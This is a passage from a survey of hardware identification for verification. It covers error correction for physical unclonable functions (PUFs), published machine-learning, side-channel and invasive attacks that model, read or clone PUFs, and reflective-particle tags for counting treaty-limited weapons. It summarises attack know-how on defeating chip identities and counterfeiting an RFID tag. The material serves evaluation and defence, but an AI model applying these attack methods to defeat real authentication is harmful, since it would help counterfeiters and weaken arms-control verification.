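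The most common way to build one for a PUF is the code-offset construction. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) that differ in enough places that a decoder can identify one even after some of its bits have changed. The simplest is the repetition code. The five-fold version has two codewords, 00000 and 11111, and the decoder chooses the one that matches most of the bits.

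At enrolment, the factory establishes a clean reference response. *Serial Polar Automorphism Ensemble Decoders for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2025) gives the example of reading the PUF several times and taking the majority value of each bit. The factory or the chip then picks a random codeword and combines it with the response by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The result is the helper data. Applying XOR twice with the same bits cancels out, so the chip can later combine a new response with the helper data and get the codeword back, with errors only where the response has changed. Here is the calculation for one key bit with the value 1:

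| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Codeword for key bit 1 | 11111 |
| Response at enrolment | 10110 |
| Helper data (codeword XOR response) | 01001 |
| Later response, with the third bit wrong | 10010 |
| Later response XOR helper data | 11011 |
| Majority vote | 1 |

The vote fails if three or more of the five bits are wrong. At a 5% error rate, the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

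or about 0.12% per key bit. A 128-bit key needs 128 votes to come out right, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.00116)¹²⁸, or about 14%. The chip would produce the wrong key at roughly one start-up in seven.

### Stronger codes

A better error-correcting code makes the key much more reliable and needs only a few more cells. Herder and colleagues describe a proposal to use a BCH code, a standard type, that turns 255 response bits into 63 secret bits and corrects up to 30 errors. At a 5% error rate, each 255-bit block fails about five times in a million. A 128-bit key needs three blocks, which use 765 cells, compared with 640 for the repetition code. The key then fails about once in 60,000 start-ups.

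Real designs often plan for much worse noise. At a 15% error rate, the five-fold repetition code would almost never produce a correct 128-bit key. For that rate, Maes and colleagues designed a generator that needs 1,536 SRAM cells and fails about once in a million attempts. It measures each cell between 10 and 100 times at enrolment and gives the more reliable cells greater weight in decoding, but this requires more storage. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) lists 13,952 bits of helper data for a reference design with the same number of cells and the same failure rate.

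Another approach is to discard the unreliable cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a design for small sensors that uses only highly stable cells, so a simple code that corrects one error is enough. This saves computing power, but the selected cells have to stay stable as the chip ages and its temperature changes.

### What the helper data reveals

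Designers assume that an attacker can read the helper data, because keeping it secret would require the storage that the PUF is meant to replace. In the worked example, an attacker who sees 01001 knows that the response was either 10110, with a key bit of 1, or 01001, with a key bit of 0. The attacker has learned which of the five cells agree with each other, which is four bits of information about the five-bit response. One bit remains unknown. If each cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the two possible responses are equally likely, and the attacker has learned nothing about the key bit.

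The same accounting applies to larger codes. The BCH code reveals 192 of the 255 response bits, so the secret can contain at most 63 bits. *Timing Attack Resilient Decoding Algorithms for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2016) explains that publishing this information is acceptable in the ideal case because the attacker is still uncertain which codeword the designer picked at random.

This no longer holds if the cells are biased. Suppose each cell has a 60% chance of starting as 1. Choosing between the responses 10110 and 01001, the attacker should bet on 10110 because it has more 1s, and will be right 60% of the time. If the helper data is 00000, the cells were either all 1s or all 0s, and betting on all 1s is right 88% of the time. Averaged over all patterns, the attacker guesses each key bit correctly 68% of the time. The chance of guessing a whole 128-bit key at the first attempt rises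 from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to roughly 1 in 2⁷⁰.

Designers usually put the corrected response through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length string, and use the output as the key. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes this as a way to remove bias. Hashing can concentrate the unpredictability that remains after the helper data is published, but it cannot add any, so a biased PUF needs more cells. Dodis and colleagues do not consider attackers who change the helper data instead of only reading it, so PUF designers have to deal with them separately.

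### The standard and commercial use

The international standard for PUFs is ISO/IEC 20897. Part 1 (2020) sets out security requirements for a PUF's output, tamper resistance and unclonability, and treats physical and mathematical unclonability as separate requirements. Part 2 (2022) covers testing and evaluation, including statistical tests on single PUFs and on batches. The requirements a PUF needs to meet depend on its use, so a verifier should ask which ones the manufacturer tested and under what conditions.

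Most commercial PUFs are weak PUFs used to generate keys. By 2017, NXP had built SRAM PUFs into its SmartMX2 security chips and Microsemi had built them into its SmartFusion programmable chips. Strong PUFs have appeared in cheaper products. Herder and colleagues describe an arbiter PUF in a radio-frequency identification chip, where the PUF and the circuit that supplied its challenges occupied less than 0.02 square millimetres.

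### What remains exposed

A chip can use a PUF-derived key as its attestation key instead of storing one in permanent memory. Someone who steals the chip while it is switched off finds only the helper data. Cutting into the chip to measure the PUF may also alter the delays or voltages that produce the response, although researchers have read some PUFs without destroying them.

Herder and colleagues note that a running chip holds the key in working memory, and that any device can emulate a weak PUF once the key has been extracted. A PUF protects a key only until the processor starts to use it, so it would not have stopped the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, which took their keys from running servers.

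Relay also remains possible. Gassend and colleagues proposed smart cards with strong PUFs, but acknowledged that a card reader could not verify that it was communicating with the original card, because someone might be relaying the messages. As a remedy, they suggested a "controlled" PUF, which outsiders can access only through a circuit physically inseparable from it. The controlled PUF can establish a secret with the verifier, which prevents an intermediary from reading or altering their messages. The intermediary can still forward them unchanged to a chip in another building.

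## How physical unclonable functions have been modelled, read and copied

Researchers have shown that common silicon PUFs can be cloned both mathematically and physically, but physical cloning is much harder. Someone with an ordinary computer can predict an arbiter PUF's responses after collecting a few thousand of them, whereas copying a memory PUF takes laboratory equipment and separate work on every chip.

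### Why an arbiter PUF is easy to model

In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a chain of switches, and the response depends on which one finishes first. The lead is the number of picoseconds by which the signal on the top path is ahead. A straight switch adds a small amount to the lead. A crossed switch swaps the signals between the two paths, which reverses the sign of the lead, and then adds a different amount.

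Take a PUF with only two switches, and write each challenge bit c as +1 for straight and −1 for crossed. The first switch contributes 3 picoseconds if straight and −1 if crossed. The second contributes 2 if straight and −4 if crossed. Following the signals through the switches gives the same result as the formula 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, where x₁ = c₁ × c₂ and x₂ = c₂:

| c₁ | c₂ | Lead, switch by switch | Lead, by the formula |
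|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −2 + 4 − 1 = 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −3 − 4 = −7 | −2 − 4 − 1 = −7 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 |

With k switches, the final lead is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + wₖ₊₁,

where xᵢ is the product of the challenge bits from switch i to the end of the chain. The weights w depend only on the delays in the particular chip. The response is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative, which makes the PUF a linear threshold function: it compares a weighted sum with a fixed threshold. The x values form the transformed challenge, and anyone can calculate them because the transformation is the same for every chip. A PUF with 64 switches therefore has 2⁶⁴ challenges but only 65 unknown numbers.

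Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can estimate those numbers from observed responses. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, tested it on simulated PUFs, using a computer worth less than €1,000. For a PUF with 64 switches, training on 640 responses took a hundredth of a second and produced a model with 95% accuracy. Training on 18,050 responses took 0.6 seconds and raised accuracy to 99.9%. A real arbiter PUF repeats only about 95% of its responses when the temperature changes by 45 °C, so even the first model predicted responses about as reliably as a real chip repeats them after such a change.

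The researchers fitted a formula to their results, which estimates that an attacker needs about 0.5 × (k + 1)/ε responses to model a PUF with k switches, where ε is the model's error rate. By this formula, the 256 response bits from a single identification are enough for a model that is wrong about 13% of the time. A verifier who tolerates mismatches in 25% of the bits, as in the earlier 256-bit example, would accept that model as the chip.

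*PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, by Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, tested whether real circuits were close enough to a simple sum of delays for modelling to work. They collected 200,000 responses from each of ten PUFs on FPGAs and ten on custom chips, and reached 99% accuracy with 6,500 responses and less than a second of computing. They also simulated ring-oscillator PUFs that reveal which of two oscillators is faster. An attacker can predict these responses by sorting the oscillators by speed. For 1,024 oscillators, about 84,000 random comparisons gave 99% accuracy.

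### More complicated arbiter PUFs

An XOR arbiter PUF sends a challenge to several arbiter chains and outputs only the XOR of their results, so an attacker cannot see the result of any single chain. Logistic regression often settles on a wrong solution and has to restart, and the expected number of restarts rises steeply with the number of chains. In the 2010 simulations, which used chains of 64 switches, modelling four chains took less than four minutes, five took two hours and six took 31 hours. Rührmair and colleagues later considered eight chains of 512 switches too difficult for their attacks to model.

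Becker showed in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015) that an attacker could model the chains one at a time. The attacker sends each challenge several times to see whether the response changes. If it does, at least one chain probably had a near tie, in which noise decided the winner. Becker's program treated the other chains as noise and searched for a set of weights that predicted near ties where the responses were unstable. It repeated the search until it had found every chain. The number of responses needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of chains, where previously it had grown exponentially.

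Adding chains also makes the PUF less useful to an honest verifier. In Becker's simulations, reliability fell from 86% with eight chains to 64% with 32. A coin toss would give 50%.

The interpose PUF, first published in 2018, was the most promising attempt to block this attack. It consists of two XOR arbiter PUFs, and the output of the first becomes an extra bit, hidden from outsiders, in the middle of the second one's challenge. In *Splitting the Interpose PUF*, Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2020) first guessed this bit at random, which was enough to train a rough model of the second part. They used that model to infer many of the hidden bits, trained a model of the first part on them, and then improved both models in turn. They found that an interpose PUF is about as hard to model as an XOR arbiter PUF with as many chains as the larger of its two parts. They also tested five more elaborate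 variants, and a general-purpose neural network modelled all of them more easily than the original. Other researchers have since adapted the reliability attack to the interpose PUF.

| Design | Data | Responses used | Computing time | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, 64 switches | Real chips | 6,500 | Under 1 second | Over 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| XOR, 5 chains of 64 | Real chips | 78,000 | 18 to 39 minutes | Over 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
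| XOR, 8 chains of 128 | Simulated | 300,000 | 3.3 hours | 95% | Becker |
| XOR, 32 chains of 128 | Simulated | 2 million | 60 hours | 84% | Becker |
| Interpose, 7 + 7 chains, 64-bit | Simulated | 40 million | 17 hours | Over 95% | Wisiol and colleagues |
| Interpose, 1 + 9 chains, 64-bit | Simulated | 750 million | About 8 weeks | Over 95% | Wisiol and colleagues |

The times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. Someone with custody of the chip can usually collect enough responses. At a million responses per second, even the last attack in the table needs only 12.5 minutes of access.

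### A commercial tag

Becker also attacked commercial radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags containing an arbiter PUF. The supplier promoted them for protecting medicines and luxury goods from counterfeiting, and some versions were meant for access control and payment. Each tag put four shuffled versions of a challenge through the same arbiter chain and output the XOR of the results.

Four runs of the identification protocol, which took less than 200 milliseconds, provided 1,024 response bits. A laptop needed about 40 seconds to turn them into a model with an average accuracy of 85.8%, while the tags themselves were only 87.5% reliable. The attack worked on all ten tags Becker tried. He loaded a model onto a programmable smartcard costing less than $25, and the supplier's test software accepted it as a genuine tag.

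The tags had a second weakness. Each tag stored its own delay values in encrypted form so that a reader could work without an internet connection. A reader with the decryption key could calculate the correct responses, but it could also clone every tag it read. This made manufacturer resistance of little use, because the manufacturer would have to give every shop the means to emulate the tags.

### What recent work adds

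New designs keep appearing with evidence that current attacks fail against them. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) reports that no machine-learning model the designers tried predicted more than 53% of their reconfigurable PUF's responses. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy usually stays between 50% and 60% until an attack succeeds, then jumps above 90%. A result of 53% could therefore mean that the PUF is unpredictable, or that the attacker needs more data or a better-suited model. The same paper notes that designs have passed standard randomness tests and fallen to modelling soon afterwards.

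Fei and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on any particular attack. They simulate more than a million random PUFs of the same design and group together those that give the same responses to a set of observed challenges. If the PUFs in a group also tend to agree about a new challenge, the observed responses contain information about the new response. For ordinary arbiter PUFs, one observed response was enough to produce a measurable bias. The same was true of the configurable tristate PUF, which nobody had yet broken, and the researchers conclude that it is not secure. The test does not establish this, because the bias shows that prediction is possible in principle but not how much computing it would take. The result is still a useful warning to designers, since a good cipher would show no such bias after one observation.

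In the same test, going beyond 32 switches or five XOR chains reduced the bias only slightly. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns against assuming that a PUF is unpredictable because it has a large number of challenges, and recommends testing its resistance to modelling directly.

Some designers have stopped trying to make the raw responses unpredictable and hide them instead. *InterPUF* (2026) describes a PUF that never lets raw response bits leave the system unprotected, for use in processors assembled from several smaller chips. Its designers model the bare circuit as a worst case and acknowledge that attacks on the finished system fail because the interface withholds the data. The verifier therefore has to trust the interface as well.

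### Reading a memory PUF

An SRAM PUF has only one response, which stays inside the chip, so modelling attacks do not apply to it. An attacker has to read the response directly. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) reports that standard failure-analysis equipment, which laboratories use to find defects in chips, can recover the full response of the most common type of PUF.

One such method, used by Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) in *Invasive PUF Analysis*, relies on the Seebeck effect, in which a temperature difference produces a voltage. A laser warms one small area of the circuit at a time, and the effect on the chip's current depends on which transistors are switched on. A scan can therefore show which cells hold a 0 and which hold a 1. The researchers applied this to an SRAM PUF and to registers, the small stores that hold data while a chip works on it. A PUF-derived key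 has to pass through registers, so protecting only the memory cells would not be enough.

Transistors also emit faint infrared light when they switch. An attacker with a sensitive detector can use this light to read memory cells or to measure the signal delays in an arbiter PUF without machine learning.

Other attacks leave the package closed. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013), in *On the effectiveness of the remanence decay side-channel to clone memory-based PUFs*, exploited the way memory cells gradually lose their contents after the power goes off, and demonstrated the attack on SRAM PUFs in two custom chips. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* describes attacks on XOR arbiter PUFs that use power and timing measurements to get information about the individual chains that the final XOR is supposed to hide. These attacks are worse for a verifier than laser readout in that a later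 inspection of the chip is less likely to find any trace of them.

### Making a second chip

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) produced what was apparently the first physical clone of a PUF. After characterising an SRAM PUF, they altered the memory of a second chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. When switched on, the second chip gave the same response as the original. Slides by Nedospasov and colleagues show the principle. The team trimmed selected transistors to tip the cells towards the values they wanted, and the memory continued to work normally.

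The PUF was a proof of concept. The edit works on individual transistors, so the effort should grow with the number of cells. The key generator by Maes and colleagues described earlier uses 1,536 cells. Focused ion beam instruments are available at chip makers and specialist laboratories, but using one requires trained staff and direct access to the circuit.

An attacker usually does not need a physical clone, because the SRAM response alone is enough to calculate the key. A clone is useful when the verifier will examine the chip itself, or when the key has to come from a chip of the genuine model running its normal firmware. It must then pass as the genuine chip physically as well as produce the right responses.

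### Altered helper data

The earlier calculations assumed that an attacker only reads the helper data, but this data is often stored in memory that an attacker can also write to. Such an attacker can change the data, restart the chip and see whether it still produces a working key.

The danger of altered helper data is clearest in ring-oscillator designs where that data lists which pairs of oscillators to compare. If an attacker changes the list so that two key bits swap places, the key is unchanged when the bits are equal and wrong when they differ. Restarting the device after each change therefore reveals whether two secret bits are equal, and enough of these comparisons leave very few possible keys. Other designs leak different information. For example, an attacker can deliberately add errors to find out which cells were already close to failing.

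A common remedy is to derive the key from both the helper data and the response. Any change to the helper data then produces a wrong key whatever the secret bits are, so the attacker learns nothing from the failure. A chip can also limit failed attempts, but the limit has to survive a loss of power.

### Restricting and limiting queries

The most effective defence against modelling is to hide the raw responses from outsiders. A controlled PUF passes them through a one-way hash function before output. Rührmair and colleagues accept that this stops their attacks unless the attacker can probe the signals inside the chip. However, one wrong bit changes the whole hash, so the chip must correct every error itself, which removes much of the simplicity that made strong PUFs attractive.

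The verifier needs a way to enrol such a PUF. Li and Zhuang describe designs in which the manufacturer reads the raw responses through a temporary connection, then permanently closes it by burning a fuse. They ask whether attackers could exploit any access that remains, and whether a chip could lock itself by mistake.

A lockdown protocol limits the number of queries. The chip releases new responses only with the verifier's authorisation, so an attacker cannot collect more than the verifier has chosen to use. According to Li and Zhuang, this also blocks reliability attacks, which depend on repeating each challenge. But the limit has to be low enough for the PUF being used. A plain arbiter PUF reveals too much in a single identification, whereas the larger interpose PUFs can release millions of responses before revealing too much.

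Verifiers can also try to choose challenges whose responses reveal as little as possible to an eavesdropper. Dumoulin, Rao and Devroye (2023), in *Active learning for fast and slow modeling attacks on Arbiter PUFs*, looked for such challenges. Such challenges may help when the attacker can only listen, but an attacker who has the chip can choose more informative ones.

Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues address the reliability problem by running each chain many times and using the majority result, which lets them combine many more chains without the output becoming random. They know of no attack that models the design in polynomial time. Becker's results partly support this approach. For eight chains, raising the reliability of each from 98% to 99.8% increased the number of responses the attack needed from 300,000 to 2.5 million, though it still succeeded.

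### Designs with hardness arguments

Wisiol and colleagues sketch why an unconditional proof that no attack can succeed is unlikely. If a PUF's behaviour follows from a moderate number of hidden values, anyone who guesses those values can quickly check them against the observed responses. Proving that nobody can find them efficiently would seem to prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. Ordinary ciphers and hash functions have the same limitation.

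Designers can still prove that modelling a PUF is at least as hard as some well-studied problem. For lattice-based PUFs, that problem is learning with errors, which involves recovering a secret from many slightly inaccurate equations. The chip derives a secret key from a weak PUF, treats each challenge as a ciphertext and outputs the decrypted bit. Predicting new responses from old ones is infeasible as long as learning with errors remains hard for the chosen parameters.

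The unpredictability now comes from cryptography, and the PUF only supplies the key, as in a device that signs its attestations. An attacker who reads the memory cells with a laser obtains that key and can answer every challenge, so the proof gives no protection against readout.

### Cost per device

Determined laboratories can defeat most silicon PUFs, so a verifier mainly needs to know how much work it takes to defeat each additional device. Becker's attack took seconds per tag once he had worked out the design. Laser readout also becomes easier with practice, but somebody must still prepare and measure every chip. If that took a week per chip, a holder might impersonate one server but would struggle to impersonate 10,000.

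The cost of an attack protects the verifier only if each attack yields just one identity. WireTap showed that in an open network that accepts any genuine processor, a single extracted key can be enough to forge attestations. If the verifier enrols each chip and notices when one identity appears in two places, the attacker must repeat the attack for every false machine.

Silicon PUFs are particularly commonly used to replace non-volatile memory, as Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues note in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*. Vincent Immler, an engineer who has worked on PUF-based enclosures, judges that they largely failed to meet expectations for key storage. *Feasibly clonable functions* supports his view, at least for SRAM PUFs, which it finds only marginally more secure than ordinary key storage. An attacker with the right laboratory can wait until the chip is on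 and attack it then.

For identification, the judgement holds most clearly for arbiter PUFs that respond directly to challenges from outsiders. They were meant to provide cheap identification without cryptography, but modelling has defeated that purpose. The judgement holds less well for a weak PUF that supplies a key for signing a verifier's challenges. This design has every weakness of key storage, but a verifier who wants to count machines can tolerate the occasional expensive theft of a key more easily than a bank protecting one master key can.

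## Reflective-particle tags and the counting of treaty-limited weapons

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit mobile missiles. Satellites could not count these as reliably as missiles in silos, because they moved around and were often under cover. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed a tag to help count them. It works much like Pappu's epoxy tile, but the random pattern sticks directly to the weapon.

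### Turning a limit into a ban

A total ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because one sighting proves a violation. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, proposed using tags to give a limit the same advantage. The verifier supplies exactly one tag for each weapon the treaty permits, and every permitted weapon carries one, so the limit works as a ban on untagged weapons.

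Suppose inspectors find 30 untagged missiles at one of a country's sites in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The country could have 120 missiles, or it could have 50 and be moving them around. To find out, inspectors would have to visit every site at once. That would take many people and reveal where all the missiles were, which might tempt the other side to strike first. If the missiles are tagged, inspectors only need to check that each one they see has a valid tag. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, applied the same idea to conventional forces in Europe, where a treaty might limit more than 140,000 items in 21 countries.

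The argument has three premises: nobody can copy a tag, nobody can move one to another weapon unnoticed, and inspectors have a real chance of seeing any weapon that breaks the limit.

Inspecting a small sample can be enough to expose a violation. In Fetter and Garwin's example, a country has put 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding each missile there, so a given missile has a 0.2% chance of discovery per inspection. The chance that all 100 escape eight inspections is 0.998⁸⁰⁰, or about 20%. Four inspections a year would therefore have an 80% chance of exposing the violation within two years, however many missiles the treaty allowed. But with only ten untagged missiles, eight inspections would have a 15% chance of exposing the violation, and reaching 80% would take about 20 years.

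The calculation also assumes that the holder lets the inspectors in. Fetter and Garwin expected a cheating country to delay or refuse an inspection that might expose it, so the verifier would usually have to act on suspicious behaviour instead of the discovery of an untagged missile. They worried that the world might then demand an untagged missile as proof. Tags also cannot reveal weapons kept entirely away from inspected sites. They can only force the holder to store, repair and test those weapons separately, which costs more and means that more people know about them.

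Preventing the transfer of a tag depends partly on where it is attached. A tag on a tank's mudguard is useless even if nobody can peel it off, because the holder can unbolt the mudguard and fit it to another tank. Fetter and Garwin suggested tagging the turret, which is valuable and hard to swap. Many missiles are kept in canisters. A tagged canister also needs a seal, because otherwise the holder could replace the missile inside.

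### Flakes in clear adhesive

Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, explains the reasoning behind Sandia's design, which he credits to his colleague Don Bauder. A counterfeiter with the same technology can duplicate anything made to a specified design, as forged credit-card holograms had shown. Counterfeiters can also copy flat patterns of any complexity and surface features at any magnification practical for field use. The hardest thing to copy is a pattern that has depth and is produced by a random process.

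The reflective particle tag is a patch of clear adhesive full of flakes of hematite, an iron oxide mineral. The flakes are about 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across. In the original version, the person applying the tag daubs the mixture onto the weapon and hardens it under an ultraviolet lamp, which fixes the flakes at random positions and angles.

The flat faces of the flakes act as tiny mirrors. A lamp lights up only the faces tilted to reflect its light into the camera, and these appear as bright points on a dark background. A lamp in another position lights up a different set. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes a reader that clamps onto a frame around the tag and takes one picture with each of four lamps. Only faces within about one degree of the right tilt appear in a picture. At enrolment, the verifier stores the four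 pictures under the tag's identifying number, and at a later inspection takes four more and compares each with the stored picture for the same lamp.

Changing the lamp exposes a printed or photographed copy, because a photograph taken under the first lamp still shows that lamp's spots under the second. In *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, Gonzales, Wang and colleagues made 3,685 comparisons between pictures of the same tag under different lamps. An average of 0.02% of the features matched, no more than between pictures of two different tags. A counterfeiter therefore has to reproduce the tilt of the flakes as well as their positions.

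The adhesive that holds the flakes also holds the tag to the weapon, so removing the tag should disturb the pattern. Tolk wanted an adhesive that grips the surface so well that the tag breaks into small pieces when someone tries to peel it off. Hill, Dressel and McCann (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, describe pull tests in which tags tended to break apart before they came off. Merkle, Horak and colleagues, in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, later tested a two-part epoxy that cures without a lamp. The tag material usually broke before the bond did, but on painted steel at −50 °C the paint failed instead. The coating beneath a tag therefore limits its resistance to transfer. Pull tests also measure only resistance to brute force, which a careful holder would avoid using.

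### Scoring a match

The reader that Hill and colleagues tested in 1990 had 20 lamps. Its software kept the brightest 1% of the pixels in each picture, lined the picture up with the stored one and calculated a score:

100 × Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the two pictures. Identical pictures score 100, and pictures with no bright pixels in common score 0. The median of the 20 scores decided whether the tag passed.

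Hill and colleagues recommended a pass mark of 20.6. They calculated that a genuine tag would fail about once in a million readings and that a different tag would pass about 3.5 times in 10²². These figures come from probability curves fitted to test readings, so they extrapolate far beyond the data. They also describe accidental confusion between tags, not forgery. If two pictures have the same number of equally bright pixels, their score is the percentage of those pixels that coincide. An imitation could therefore pass by matching only about a fifth of the bright pixels in a typical picture.

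Such a low pass mark makes the other checks important. Tolk wanted inspectors to use a microscope to check that the flakes had the right size, shape and material, that the reflections really came from them, and that nobody had tampered with the tag. He thought this would be much simpler if inspectors could also remove tags at random and analyse them at home, because that threat would deter most attacks. He had less faith in comparing photographs by eye, because experienced operators could match the "constellations" reliably but could not always tell if one had moved slightly, as it might in a careful counterfeit.

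### Published tests

In the field test of November 1990, operational staff applied tags to samples of weapon materials and read them in sunlight, indoor light, darkness and cold. The predicted rate of false acceptance was two in 100 million, but the reader rejected too many genuine tags, especially in extreme cold. A tag also scored higher when it was read with the same set of equipment that had taken its reference pictures. In separate tests with salt fog and fungus, the scores of tags on steel and aluminium fell by more than 15 points as the metal around them corroded.

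By 2009 Sandia was using newer image-recognition software, which finds distinctive patches in two pictures and looks for a shift, rotation and change of scale that lines them up. Gonzales and colleagues compared one picture of each of 244 tags with all 4,932 pictures in a database, making about 1.2 million comparisons. When the tag and the lamp were the same, 45% of the features matched on average, and the lowest match was 3.28%, from pictures that were out of focus. The highest match for a pair that should not match was 0.46%, so any pass mark between the two would have given no errors. Only 1,005 of the comparisons were between pictures that should have matched, and no errors in that many comparisons is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 0.3%.

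The 2009 software could not detect a small altered area in an otherwise genuine tag. That matters when the tag also serves as a seal, because the holder might cut through it and repair the cut. Gonzales and colleagues planned to look for such changes by subtracting one picture of the tag from the other.

Merkle and colleagues then tried an automated prototype with two lamps, removing and repositioning the reader between readings. In 1,543 trials on three tags, the prototype failed 14% of the time, mostly because it could not read the printed label. It verified the tag in the other 86%. The trials measured how reliably the prototype handled genuine tags, so they did not measure false acceptance.

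### A reader that does not touch the weapon

The clamped reader needs a flat frame and physical contact. In *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* (2013), Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues pointed out that some surfaces are curved and some holders do not want an inspector's equipment to touch the item. Their handheld reader works from about 10 centimetres away. Software shows crosshairs on a screen to help the operator align the reader, and when the alignment is good enough the camera takes about 100 pictures in a second or so.

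| | Clamped reader | Handheld reader |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 4 | 3 |
| Camera | 1.3 megapixels | 4 megapixels |
| Tolerance for a flake's tilt | ±1.7° | ±6° |
| Smallest detail it can distinguish | 19 micrometres | 12 micrometres |

The handheld reader has to accept a wider range of angles because nobody can hold it perfectly still. This gives a counterfeiter about three and a half times as much room for error in the tilt of each flake. But the reader's sharper camera records more about each flake's shape. Smartt and colleagues combined these factors into a rough measure of how distinctive a picture is, and the handheld reader scored three times better. They acknowledge that no such formula can capture how hard a tag is to replicate.

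Their 2014 test made only 24 comparisons, using two tags. When the tag was the same, between 8% and 36% of the features matched, against an arbitrary pass mark of 5%. When the tag was different, almost none matched, but the "counterfeit" was the other genuine tag. Sandia's patent, *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags* (2020), covers the same method of guided alignment followed by a rapid burst of pictures.

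### Defeats that remain secret

Jim Fuller, who managed tag research at the US Department of Energy from 1990 to 1992, writes in *US START TID Development Program* (2006) that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defeated Sandia's first version of the tag in 1988 or 1989 on behalf of the US military's Joint Staff. The government then paid for a larger programme in which one laboratory developed each tag and another attacked it. Livermore attacked an improved version of the particle tag, which a government working group accepted in 1991–92.

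Fuller reports that the government classified much of this work, especially the methods of defeat and the successes. He does not say whether Livermore copied the first tag or transferred it, or what Sandia changed afterwards. The Department of Energy's public record of *Reflective Particle Tag (RPT) System Performance Evaluation* (2012) has no abstract.

Public assurances of the tag's security come mainly from Sandia, which developed it. Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag, and in 2013 Sandia's researchers still described it as resistant to copying and undetected removal. They may be right, but none of the tests described above checked whether the reader could detect a deliberate forgery or a transferred tag. Even the classified results may not apply to newer versions. Merkle and colleagues note that the ultraviolet-cured adhesive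 was extensively evaluated for security, and that the replacement epoxy would need its own evaluation.

### Whose reader it is

Fuller recalls that the designers of the treaty tags assumed the verifier could protect the tag reader. This is reasonable if inspectors bring the reader with them, never leave it unattended and take it home. But the holder has reasons to object to foreign electronics near a nuclear weapon, because they might collect secrets or cause damage. Smartt and colleagues describe situations in which the holder applies and reads the tag while the inspector only watches. The verifier then depends on equipment that the holder may have altered.

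The verifier has to know that the tag reader gives true results, and the holder has to know that it is safe and records nothing beyond what the treaty allows. If either side has the reader to itself before the inspection, the other has reason to distrust it. Fetter and Garwin suggested that the verifier supply twice as many tags as necessary and let the holder pick half at random to take apart. The same procedure could reassure a holder about readers, provided that the verifier keeps the remaining ones in sight until the inspection.

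Fetter and Garwin also considered a sealed device that would check the tag and output only "yes" or "no". This would stop the verifier from tracking individual weapons, a serious concern for a country that relies on hiding its missiles. But inspectors would have no picture to examine for themselves, so the result would depend entirely on the integrity of the device.

The reference pictures need protection too. The 1990 system kept them on a removable disk, and the handheld prototype stores its reference features on the computer attached to the reader. Fetter and Garwin point out that the pattern can be public, because knowing where the flakes are does not let anyone rebuild them in three dimensions. The risk is that someone could alter the records or feed old pictures into the reader in place of a real tag. A verifier can guard against altered records by keeping its own copy at home and repeating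 the comparison there.

### What the treaty used

The United States spent about $30 million over six years on tags and seals for START, the 1991 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Pentagon ordered work on the particle tag to stop on 18 April 1991, three months before the two countries signed. According to Fuller, the two countries settled on unique identifiers that the inspected country would supply and apply, and that inspectors had the right to read.

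Such identifiers can show that a missile's number is on the declared list, but they offer little protection against copying, because the country that makes one can make another with the same number. Fuller did not know why the negotiators gave up the more secure tags, but he thought one or both governments might have found them too complicated or too intrusive.

START's identifiers were for missiles. In *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials*, Fetter observes that arms control agreements had concentrated on missiles, bombers and launchers and largely ignored warheads. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require counting objects that their owners may not let anyone touch.

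### The buddy tag

Sandia proposed a tag for this situation in the early 1990s, and DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, revived it with a prototype built at Sandia and Princeton University. A "buddy tag" stays near a warhead without touching it. Each country receives one for every warhead it declares, and an inspection has four steps:

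1. The verifier announces which site it will inspect, and the site closes to traffic.
2. The holder promptly switches on the site's buddy tags, which begin to record any movement.
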